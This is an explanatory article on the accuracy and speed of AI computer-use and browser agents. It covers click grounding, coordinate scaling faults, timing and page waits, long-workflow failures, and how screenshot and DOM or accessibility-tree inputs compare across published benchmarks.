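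All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The study is still a reason to be careful with a single average, since a model can do well when a button is called by its usual name and badly when it is correctly described in other ways.

In the test where no model exceeded 32% overall, Jahin and Parvez looked more closely at descriptions that use spatial relations. Accuracy varied widely with the relation. The top five models found the first or second item in a list 80% to 83% of the time. The best model for "left of" and "right of", Claude Opus 4.7, was right 51% of the time. The best for "above" and "below", GPT-5, was right 32% of the time.

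Each pair of opposite instructions referred to two elements. When the models clicked one of the two, they chose the correct one 89% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. For "inside" and "outside" a panel, or "visible" and "hidden", they were correct about 55% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The models also did better with "left of" (97%) than with "right of" (72%).

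Many misses on the researchers' artificial screens were close. Counting any click within two target diagonals of the centre raised accuracy to between 60% and 76%. On real desktop screenshots, strict accuracy was almost zero for every model, which is hard to reconcile with the 57.4% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored on ScreenSpot-Pro in the study by Fu and colleagues. Jahin and Parvez had to convert many positions because providers shrink large screenshots, and they report anomalies in some models' coordinates. The conversion could explain part of the near-zero result. The artificial screens are better evidence about spatial words, although the test includes no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

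### When the model is right and the click is wrong

Faulty conversion also affects working agents. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent for a competition in which software had to find answers on live websites. Although all four submissions used Claude Opus 4.6, the agent's score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 because Han repaired the program between the model and the browser. The higher score was enough for second place.

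The worst fault misplaced every click. The program sent screenshots of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the service shrank them to about 1,440 by 810 before the model received them. The program should have multiplied the model's coordinates by 4/3 to fit the full-size page, but it used them almost unchanged. On a film database, the model gave the position (287, 400) for the "Movie" option, which was correct in the smaller image, and the program clicked well above and to the left of the option. None of the agent's 1,312 recorded clicks were in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen.

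After the repair, the agent's clicks landed within 1 to 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. It completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8. That version included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the repair, because misplaced clicks had kept the agent trying until it ran out of steps.

Other faults were smaller and harder to spot:

- The browser draws some drop-down lists outside the page itself, so an open list never appeared in the screenshot. In one task the model clicked the same drop-down nine times and gave up.
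- The instructions told the model that it could submit text by ending it with a line break. The program never pressed Enter. Of 356 typing actions, 79 relied on it.
- Some charts and document viewers embedded from other sites ignored ordinary clicks.
- In 15 of 305 practice runs, the model added stray control markers to its replies, and the program typed them into search boxes. Of the 13 runs that Han could score, 12 failed.

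Han's program also misreported results. It compared the page before and after each action, but at first it checked only the main page and not the frames embedded in it. After a successful click in one of those frames, it reported that nothing had changed, and the model abandoned a step that had worked.

Live sites change from day to day, so some of the 26-point rise may be luck, though chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap on 100 tasks. In a test that counts only finished tasks, all of these failures would look like bad clicking by the model. ScreenSpot-Pro, by contrast, needs no browser or live page, so a model that scores 92.7% on it can still miss much more often on a real site if the program around it is faulty.

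### Dragging

To drag, an agent has to press the mouse button at one point, hold it and release it at another. If a model hit each point 92.7% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get both right about 86% of the time (0.927²). This is only an illustration, because the end of a drag often has no target box. Suppose a slider on a hotel site is 200 pixels wide and covers prices from 0 to 1,000 euros. Each pixel is then worth five euros, so a ten-pixel miss that would be harmless on a wide button changes the price limit by 50 euros. A person sees the number change while moving the slider, but an agent usually sees it only in the next screenshot.

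There is no widely reported score for dragging comparable to ScreenSpot-Pro's for clicking. ScreenSpot-Pro and the test by Jahin and Parvez use only click targets. Desktop-Delta Bench, from July 2026, tests whether models can recognise past actions from screenshots, but a model could do this well without being able to perform the actions.

The closest evidence comes from *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests browser agents on complicated web pages. It has 420 tasks on 108 real sites, and the tasks need seven complex actions on average, such as dragging a map or setting a date range. The researchers ran commercial agents on 198 tasks in November and December 2025 and tested several models in an open-source agent.

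Manipulating nodes had the lowest average score of any type of action, 8.7%, followed by selecting a date range, at 11.0%. Xu and colleagues say both require moving the pointer precisely within controls made of several parts. Neither tests only dragging, since many calendars, for example, accept two clicks.

An AI judge scored each action indirectly, from the agent's final answer and the pages it cited, so these numbers don't mean that agents fail nine drags out of ten. If an agent set the dates correctly but left the resulting price out of its answer, the judge would probably mark the action as failed. The scoring was so strict that twelve computer science graduate students, given an hour for each task, passed only 35% of the action checks and fully completed 10% of the tasks. The researchers found that the students could perform the individual steps but usually failed because they forgot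 one requirement in a long list. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, passed 67% of the action checks. Manus fully completed 8% of the tasks, the most of any agent.

CAP shows which actions gave agents the most trouble in late 2025, but not the error rate for dragging. It also doesn't include any agents built on the models that later did so well at clicking.

The best available clue to how accurately agents select text is the VS Code test by Mittal and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 placed the cursor correctly on only about a fifth of first tries. Dragging across a phrase takes two such placements, but an agent can often avoid dragging by using the keyboard. Han gave WebFovea a command that types a date straight into a standard date field, so the agent doesn't need to use the calendar.

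### Reading charts, small text and changes

Agents in CAP did even worse at reading values from charts and tables. Their average score was 0.000, and Xu and colleagues report that the agents tried the step and failed rather than skipping it. People passed only 34% of the perception checks overall, so strict marking may have lowered the agents' score too, but a zero is hard to explain by strict marking alone.

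Chart reading improved quickly in 2026. Surge AI had professionals write questions about the charts they use at work, such as wind roses, contour maps and candlestick charts, for a test called Chartography. A model may have to estimate a value with no label or follow one line through several that overlap. The best model scored 45% when Surge AI described the test. Anthropic's November table, for models without tools, gives these results:

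| Model | Chartography |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% |

The best models still get more than a quarter of the answers wrong. These charts are difficult, and a simple bar chart on a shop's website should cause less trouble. *ChartMuseum* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial charts whose answers didn't appear as text, so models had to read them visually. The models of the time got worse as the charts became more complex, while people stayed about as accurate. Repeating the experiment with the models in the table would be useful, because a higher average doesn't show whether this weakness has gone.

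On a web page, an agent also has to find a value before it can read it. Many charts show exact numbers only in a label that appears under the pointer, so Han added a hover command. The agent must then notice what has changed. In CAP, agents scored 9.2% at judging whether part of a page was expanded or collapsed, which a designer may show only by pointing a small arrow down instead of sideways. An agent that misjudges this may click an open menu and close it.

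There is less evidence on how well agents read small text. When Jahin and Parvez heavily blurred their screenshots, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell only from 22.0% to 16.7%. The model probably relied more on layout than on lettering, although its accuracy was already low. Layout may be enough to find a button, but not to copy a price. Some sites use a special font that shows normal digits on screen while the page's code holds other characters. On such a page the screenshot is the only reliable source, and Han's agent had to read the number from it.

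### A hundred clicks in a row

If every click has the same chance *e* of missing, and one miss ruins the task, an agent has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* clicks. With a 1% miss rate, it would complete 100 clicks 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With GPT-6 Astra's 7.3% miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro, it would complete them about once in 2,000 attempts. To complete them 90% of the time, it could miss only about one click in 950.

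Claude Fable 5 missed 12.7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. If it missed that often and never corrected a mistake, it would complete a ten-click task only 26% of the time. Yet it completed 86.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Most targets in ordinary software are probably larger than ScreenSpot-Pro's, and an agent can use the keyboard for some steps. It can also notice a miss and click again.

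Suppose the agent notices a share *d* of its misses and retries after each one. An attempt then hits the target with probability 1 − *e*, misses and leads to another attempt with probability *ed*, or misses without the agent noticing. The chance that a step eventually succeeds is

*s* = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *ed*)

and the chance of completing 100 steps is *s*¹⁰⁰:

| Share of misses noticed | 1% of clicks miss | 7.3% of clicks miss |
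|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.05% |
| Half | 60% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 46% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

An agent that misses 7.3% of its clicks and notices 99% of the misses does slightly better than one that misses 1% and notices 90%. Retrying missed clicks adds little work, about eight extra clicks per hundred steps in the first case, but checking the page after every step adds more.

The OSWorld-Verified results are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Corrections can't account for the whole gain, because some tasks take more than 15 steps even without mistakes. More steps don't help every model. OpenAI's computer-use-preview, from 2025, scored 31.3% with 50 steps and 30.5% with 100.

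The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. GPT-6.1-Sol missed the small "Chip planner" icon all three times, and would probably have missed it on a fourth try at the same size. The agent then has to do something different, such as zooming in or using a menu. Han found that telling the model an action had failed wasn't enough to change its behaviour, so WebFovea also limits how often the agent may repeat some actions.

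A retry can also do harm if the first click worked. If the bistro's confirmation page loads slowly, an agent may conclude that its click on "Request reservation" missed, click again and book a second table.

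## If agents click accurately, why are they still slow?

The click itself takes a fraction of a second. Most of an agent's time goes on capturing the screen, running the model and waiting for the page to react. If an agent goes round the loop *n* times, a task takes roughly

*T* = *n*(*c* + *m* + *a* + *w*)

Here *c* is the time to capture and send the screenshot, *m* is the time the model takes to respond, *a* is the time to carry out the action, and *w* is the wait for the page. Each pass through the loop is a turn. More accurate clicking lowers *n* because the agent has fewer missed clicks to correct, but it does little to shorten each turn.

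*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on identical virtual machines. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per task on 50 OSWorld tasks and scored 90.8%. It averaged 5.9 turns per task, so each turn took about 15 seconds. The model and the program that calls it took about 13 of those seconds, and capturing the screen, acting and waiting took the other two or so.

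The published human time for OSWorld is about 112 seconds, so the best agents may already be about as fast as people on short desktop tasks. But the human time comes from the full set of 369 tasks, and a fair comparison would need human times for the same 50 tasks.

Agents were much slower in 2025. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they say should take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds. They timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks:

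| Part of the loop | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the next action | 53% | 75% |
| Reflecting on results or judging plans | 34% | 23% |
| Finding the coordinates | 4% | 2% |
| Taking the screenshot | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Carrying out the action | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Instant, perfect grounding would have saved these agents almost no time per turn. Misses slowed them more by adding turns. Poor grounding caused 23% of GTA1's errors and added as many as 30 steps to a single task.

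The time per turn also grew as a task went on. Both agents sent the model the full history of earlier steps with each request, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. If *m* rises steadily to three times its starting value, its average is twice that value, so a long task takes about twice as long as it would if every turn were as fast as the first few.

Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out the shortest sequence of steps a person would need for each OSWorld task. Even the best of 16 agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps.

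### Workflows that take a person an hour or more

Small delays add up in long tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide in a PDF, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain.

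The researchers host 31 websites themselves, so the pages don't change between tests. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Most are automatic checks of the final files and site data. A model judges the rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score.

With one action per turn, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 turns per task. The test program pauses for three seconds after each action, so the pauses alone added about 16 minutes (318 × 3 = 954 seconds). These are the main results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 turns:

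| Model | Actions per turn | Turns per task | Cost per task | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 191 | $76.10 | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 103 | $72.40 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 318 | $35.80 | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 161 | $33.60 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 95 | $25.50 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
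| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 253 | $22.30 | 8.3% | 41.5% |

A user who needs finished work also pays for the failed attempts. Including those, each finished workflow cost about $350 with Opus 4.8 in its better setting and about $200 with GPT-5.5 (cost divided by binary completion).

Clicks made up 27.4% of all actions, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%. Their shares of the time could be quite different. *MyAG* (2026) reports that, in a test of a web agent, scrolling accounted for nearly 30% of calls but only about 11% of the time spent on actions, while waiting took the longest per call. The large share of terminal commands means that agents were often already working around the graphical interface.

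### Several actions in one turn

Batching, or sending several actions in one turn, cut the number of turns by almost half for both Opus models, but it cut costs by only about 5% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also made more tool calls with batching, 597 per task compared with 318 without it.

An agent that batches can also get further before it reaches a limit on turns. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives partial scores at three limits. GPT-5.5, which batches, scored 46.7% after 150 turns and 49.5% after 300. Opus 4.7 with single actions scored 20.3% after 150 turns and 39.8% after 300. After 500 turns it scored 49.1%, close to GPT-5.5's score after 300.

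Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, to one action per screenshot. Its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. That is a 44% increase, while the average number of turns rose from 7.1 to 16.5. Time rose less than the number of turns because single-action turns were shorter.

Astra saved time on one spreadsheet task by doing more in each turn. It had to clean up a column of film titles, and it succeeded in all five runs. In one run it entered formulas for successive rows, which took seven turns and 97 seconds. In another it selected the whole range, entered one formula for all the rows and saved the file, which took two turns and 40 seconds.

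Batching doesn't always help. When Kimi K3 could batch tool calls, it became faster and more accurate at its maximum reasoning setting, but slower and slightly less accurate at its high setting.

### Few slow turns or many quick ones

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran agents on 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Dividing the average time by the average number of turns gives the last column:

| Model and reasoning setting | Partial score | Turns | Minutes per task | Seconds per turn |
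|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | 51 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 60.2% | 217 | 51 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 52.1% | 147 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 39.1% | 237 | 33 | 8 |
| Kimi K3, max | 28.5% | 66 | 80 | 73 |

Astra had the shortest total time even though three other models took less time per turn. It needed about a third as many turns as Opus 5 and less than a quarter as many as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kimi K3 also needed few turns, but it generated about 124,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 14,000, and each turn took more than a minute.

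This is why lowering a model's reasoning effort can make the whole task slower. On the shorter OSWorld tasks, Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds at low effort and 268 at medium. At low effort it generated fewer tokens but needed 56 calls per task instead of 33, often because it repeated actions that had already failed. In some runs it kept trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it.

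More thinking doesn't always raise an agent's score, either. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, but medium took twice as long. On OSWorld 2.0, going from low to medium raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%. A developer therefore has to test the settings on tasks like the ones the agent will do.

### How long to wait for the page

Most test programs wait a fixed time after each action before taking the next screenshot. In the standard OSWorld program, about 2.5 seconds pass between a click and the new screenshot, and two of those seconds are a deliberate pause. Shortening that pause seems like an easy way to save time.

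Aggarwal and colleagues removed the two-second pause and sped up the rest of the program, so that a new screenshot arrived within 28 milliseconds of a click. The time Astra's program spent acting and taking screenshots fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. Yet the average task took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5, because screenshots now often arrived before the page had changed. In one run, Astra opened a "Save As" dialog and received a screenshot taken before it appeared. An extra call to the model was needed to request another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, and by then the dialog was there.

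The right pause depends on the page, and developers haven't agreed on one. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found pauses from zero to ten seconds in the official OSWorld agent scripts. They ran MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large vision-language model, on 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks with the usual fixed pauses. Tasks took an average of 666 seconds, including 197 seconds outside the model calls. In 9.6% of turns, the agent received a screenshot before the page was ready.

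Their remedy, NightWatch, adds a very small model that watches the screen ten times a second. It answers fixed questions, such as whether the page is still loading or whether a dialog has appeared. Simple rules then use the answers to do three things:

- end the wait as soon as the page has settled
- stop the main model and start the turn again if something important appears while it is reasoning
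- discard a click if its target has moved or disappeared.

NightWatch cut the time outside the model calls by a third, from 197 seconds to 133. The whole task took 615 seconds, only 8% less than before, because the main model still took most of the time. Even with no time spent outside the model calls, the task would have taken almost eight minutes. The success rate was 68.0% with NightWatch and 66.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

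A simpler version, which waited until the pixels stopped changing, took 771 seconds per task, compared with 612 for NightWatch in a matching run. A page can pause and then continue loading, so a pause alone is a poor sign that the page is ready.

### When the page changes first

Su and colleagues cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. A pop-up drifting across the page at ten pixels a second moves 65 pixels in that time, more than the width of most close buttons, so an agent can locate the button exactly and still miss it.

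In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a hotel booking, a promotional pop-up keeps moving while the model decides what to do, so the click lands where the close button used to be. Yuan and colleagues class this as a timing failure, since the agent has understood the page. A person closes the pop-up without much thought. The site could solve the problem by keeping the pop-up still.

Other changes, such as a notification that appears and vanishes between two screenshots, leave the agent nothing to click on or read. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks around such changes in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) compares agents on screens that pause while the model thinks and on screens that keep running. Its tasks include a login code that expires and a button that moves.

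NightWatch can prevent some bad clicks. In a colour-matching game, the main model chose a cyan square, but the squares changed places during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square, and the next attempt succeeded. On 49 tasks with changing pages, such as live dashboards and games, NightWatch raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. The results varied by four or five points between runs, so the true gain could be close to zero.

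Restarting doesn't help if the page changes again before the model finishes its next answer. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, had the model prepare its responses while the screen wasn't changing. The model wrote a small set of rules, each with a condition, an action and a deadline, which the program could then follow without calling the model. This worked when the model could list the right responses in advance, and did worse than the alternatives when it couldn't. An agent could prepare to close a pop-up this way, but not to answer an unexpected question from a customer.

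Yuan and colleagues found continuous movement in only six of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks. In ten tasks, new information arrives during the work, which is a different problem because the agent has time to read it but may never check for it.

### Newer results and the 40-minute task

Opus 4.8's 20.6% binary completion was the best result in June. Scores have risen a lot since then, but the test conditions differ too much for a simple ranking. Steel.dev, which collects scores for browser and computer-use agents, lists these among others:

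| Model | Partial score | Binary completion | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, August version of the tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI, August version, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, August version with modified tasks and grading |

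The two Snorkel results are the easiest to compare. Claude Fable 5.2's November score is on the later OSWorld 2.1, so it can't be ranked with the others. Even so, binary completion was well below the partial score in every result that includes both, so many agents were still leaving workflows nearly finished.

Speed has improved along with accuracy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The times are simulated and cover only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI also updated Codex, the program through which Astra operates a computer. Together, the new model and program completed tasks on Mind2Web, a web benchmark, 1.9 times as fast as before.

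Comparing Astra's average of 40 minutes with the human median of 1.6 hours would mean little. The human figure covers all 108 workflows, and OpenAI gives no separate human time for the offline ones, while Astra's average includes tasks it didn't finish. Astra's times also vary widely between studies. Aggarwal and colleagues measured only 15 to 21 minutes at its two highest reasoning settings, though on a different selection of tasks and with a different set-up.

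OpenAI also offers a fast mode for Astra that is up to twice as fast and costs twice as much. This lowers *m* in the time equation but doesn't change the number of turns or the pauses.

### Why long workflows fail

Yuan and colleagues examined the agents' attempts and concluded that the agents usually performed individual actions on the screen well. They failed mainly because they lost track of the user's requirements, missed information that wasn't on the current screen, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it.

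In one task, the agent fills in a purchase order while messages in a team chat change the budget and the approved supplier. Claude Opus 4.7 worked mostly through the visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed an approval for one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. In a visa application task, weaker agents submitted the form without the required financial evidence, although they could have asked a simulated user for it.

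Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work together made up less than 7% of the agents' activity. Agents also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

These findings weaken the case for blaming the interface. A structured tool could submit the purchase order in one call, but the agent would still have to know which message about the budget was the latest. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, APIs and files, and still completed only 13.0% of the workflows. Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to such methods and about 37% to the graphical interface, and completed more. So an agent can avoid much of the clicking and still fail, though this comparison doesn't show that using the interface is better, because the two models differ in many other ways.

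But the interface is also part of the problem. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gap to work that needs close timing or visual checking, such as closing the moving pop-up or making sure an edited video looks right. About 42% of the workflows require precise visual or spatial judgement.

A slow interface may also cause some of the forgetting. Yuan and colleagues found that agents could lose details gathered early in a task that took hundreds of steps, and an agent that needs fewer turns has less history to track. Batching raised Opus 4.7's binary completion from 13.9% to 18.2%, which fits this explanation, but the difference is only about five workflows and the partial score didn't improve. The failure analysis also covers models from the first half of 2026, and newer models that finish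 more workflows may fail for different reasons. Researchers would have to give one model the same long workflows through both the pages and structured tools to separate the interface's effect from the model's.

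## Can agents avoid the picture by reading the page's code?

Agents can avoid the picture on many pages by naming an element from the DOM or the accessibility tree instead of giving its position. But a page's code can use many times more tokens than a screenshot, and it leaves out much of what a visitor sees. When researchers have tested both kinds of input on the same tasks, neither has consistently performed better.

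### One line per element

A program made the earlier list of roles, names and references for the bistro's form by serialising the page, which means going through the tree and writing one line of text for each element. The text can also include parts of the page that are off the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that the model may therefore be able to choose a button that a screenshot agent would first have to scroll to.

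The method depends on the developer having given each element a role and a name. Suppose the bistro's submit button is a green arrow with no text. A developer could write it in either of these ways:

```
<div class="arrow" onclick="send()"></div>

<button class="arrow" onclick="send()"
        aria-label="Request reservation"></button>
```

The two can look identical on the screen. In the serialised tree they might come out like this:

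```
generic [ref_7]
button "Request reservation" [ref_8]
```

The first line gives the model no reason to click, and some programs drop such lines to save space. If the developer had put the words "Request reservation" inside the div, the tree would show them as ordinary text instead of a button.

The reference carries no meaning, but it can affect what the model does. When Wei, Wu and colleagues shuffled the references on otherwise unchanged pages (*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, 2026), Qwen3-VL-235B chose a different element in 12.5% of steps, and a much smaller Qwen model did so in 20.0%. Browsers assign new references in each snapshot, so an agent can behave differently on the same page just because the references changed.

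### Pages too long to read

*Prune4Web* (2025) puts the DOM of a typical modern page at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens for WorkArena, a set of tasks in the business software ServiceNow.

Accessibility trees are much shorter. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) measured an average of 6,437 tokens per step across four models on WebArena, a test with 812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. That is still several times what a screenshot uses, so using the tree instead doesn't always save tokens.

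Most of this text is irrelevant to the task. In recordings of people using 137 real websites, Kwon and Lee found an average of 2,473 elements per page and a median of six actions on each. Of the actions that stayed on a page, 52.9% didn't add or remove any elements, so an agent that rereads the tree after every action mostly processes the same text again.

To find out how little of a page's code an agent needs, Enomoto and colleagues took pages on which agents had succeeded and searched for the smallest set of pieces whose removal made the agent fail. On WorkArena, that set averaged about two pieces, such as the text of one element and an attribute of another, but it is hard to know in advance which pieces they will be.

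Shortening the page before the model reads it is called pruning. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a simple rule that needs no model. If a button has the name "Search" and contains the text "Search", the program deletes the second copy. Other methods try to judge what the task requires. Prune4Web has a model suggest keywords, which a program then uses to score the elements. *FocusAgent* (2025) has a model select the relevant parts itself. Enomoto and colleagues timed several methods on WorkArena pages:

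| Method | How it chooses | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | matches words in the task and earlier actions | 0.12 |
| Accessibility filter | keeps elements that are also in the accessibility tree | 0.27 |
| Search by meaning | compares elements with the task using a small model | 2.95 |
| *Prune4Web* | scores elements with keywords from a large model | 28.3 |
| *FocusAgent* | has a large model read the page and select elements | 105.7 |

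Without pruning, a whole step took 65.7 seconds, so FocusAgent took longer to shorten the page than the agent would have taken to read it. The comparison puts FocusAgent at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for the accessibility tree, which is shorter. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that FocusAgent cuts those trees by more than half on average.

The best compromise was a small program that a model had written and improved using examples from the same benchmark. It cut the time per step to 30.2 seconds and kept 84% of the original success rate. Such a program may not work as well elsewhere. On WorkArena, the agent often needed attributes such as an element's value or ID, while on WebLinx, a test of single actions on many websites, it mostly needed the text.

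Kwon and Lee lost less by pruning whole regions of the page. Their method divides the tree into parts such as a menu or a product card, and a small model writes a short description of each. The main model reads the descriptions and chooses which regions to see in full. After that, the program updates only what has changed. The average length fell from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens per step, and the success rate rose by 2.3 points on average. In a closer analysis of whole tasks, the median saving was only 25%, because choosing the regions also uses tokens.

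### What the text leaves out

If the bistro drew its floor plan on a canvas, the tree probably wouldn't show which table is by the window. Embedded frames are less of a problem, because a program can often read the code inside them. This can help even when the model never receives the code, as it did with Han's WebFovea, the screenshot agent from the earlier section on clicking. In one task the agent had to choose Bolivia from a list in an embedded Tableau dashboard, and its ordinary click had no effect. Han's program detected that nothing in the frame had changed and sent a click through the frame's code instead. The agent then finished the task, which it had failed in every earlier run.

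Hidden and covered elements can mislead either kind of agent. If a cookie notice covers the reservation form, the tree may still list the form's button as available. Conversely, Kulikowski and More warn that an agent's visual analysis may discard a button under a transparent overlay, even though a person can see the button.

The tree also records how elements are nested, which often differs from how they are arranged on screen. In Kwon and Lee's example, a shop's product grid becomes a sequence of headings, links, images and prices. A visitor can tell from the borders and spacing which price belongs to the headphones and which to the shoes, but the agent has to infer it from the order. According to *A11y-Compressor* (2026), methods for shortening trees often overlook this mismatch and so lose spatial relationships.

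### Numbers drawn on the screenshot

Set-of-Mark, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets a model work from a screenshot without giving coordinates. On a web page, a program finds the elements in the page's code and draws a number on each one in the screenshot. The model outputs "click 14", and the program clicks the element with that number. The model can use the photograph of the terrace to choose what to click, and the browser supplies the exact position.

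Many agents pair the numbered picture with text. A prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) includes an accessibility tree that uses the same numbers as the screenshot, with a note that some elements in the tree won't be in the picture. But the program can only number the elements it lists, so if it overlooks the bistro's unlabelled div, the green arrow gets no number.

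*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that works mainly from the accessibility tree. When a control is missing from the tree, a vision model finds the clickable areas in a screenshot and gives them references in the same format, so the main model can use both kinds in the same way. A calendar day might become ref=5 "14 November". Names also make safety rules easier to write, since the program can block any click on an element labelled "delete" or "refund" until the user confirms it.

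*Tactile* (2026) applies a similar order to desktop programs. The agent tries the accessibility data first, then text recognition, then general vision. A screenshot can show the word "Send", but usually not whether that word is on a button that is ready to use.

### The same tasks with different input

Wei and colleagues ran the same simple agent with different views of the page. They used tasks from VisualWebArena, many of which depend on pictures, and from WebArena, where text is usually enough. These are the success rates for two models:

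| Tasks | Model | Accessibility tree | Plain screenshot | Numbered screenshot and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads (VisualWebArena) | Qwen3-VL-235B | 17.4% | 25.0% | 27.2% |
| Classified ads (VisualWebArena) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Forum (VisualWebArena) | Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.3% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| Forum (VisualWebArena) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.9% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Forum (WebArena) | Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9% | 19.2% | 22.1% |
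| Forum (WebArena) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.3% | 9.6% | 13.5% |

The researchers treat differences below about four points in this table as noise. When they repeated a run without changing anything, 12% to 14% of the outcomes changed. Combined input clearly beat the tree on the classified ads but lost to it on WebArena with the larger model.

Combined input was never more than 2.2 points ahead of the best single input for the tasks. Its main benefit was that nobody had to know in advance which single input would work best. How the program wrote the text also mattered a lot. On WebArena, the larger model got its best score, 35.6%, with the flat list of numbered elements and no picture.

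Screenshots made a bigger difference in *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI agents build websites with pop-ups, cookie notices and slow loading, then tested models on 934 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of them with the DOM and screenshots, and 59.2% with the DOM alone. Gemini 3 Flash completed 67.1% and 51.2%. Without screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro lost only about six points on the easiest tasks but 23 on the hardest. The researchers deliberately made the harder tasks more visually complex, so the loss on a plain booking form would probably be smaller. They didn't test screenshots alone.

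Leaving out screenshots didn't reliably save money either. On tasks of medium difficulty, Gemini 3 Flash used 304,000 input tokens with screenshots and 854,000 without them, because it needed more than twice as many turns. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro used somewhat fewer tokens without screenshots but failed far more often.

*Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) describes another comparison, in which two existing agents used the same language model on 45 tasks. Agent-E, which reads a shortened DOM, succeeded more often than WebVoyager, which relies on screenshots with numbered labels. Agent-E used about 1.6 million tokens, compared with WebVoyager's 4.6 million. The agents differ in much more than their input, so the gap can't be attributed to the code alone.

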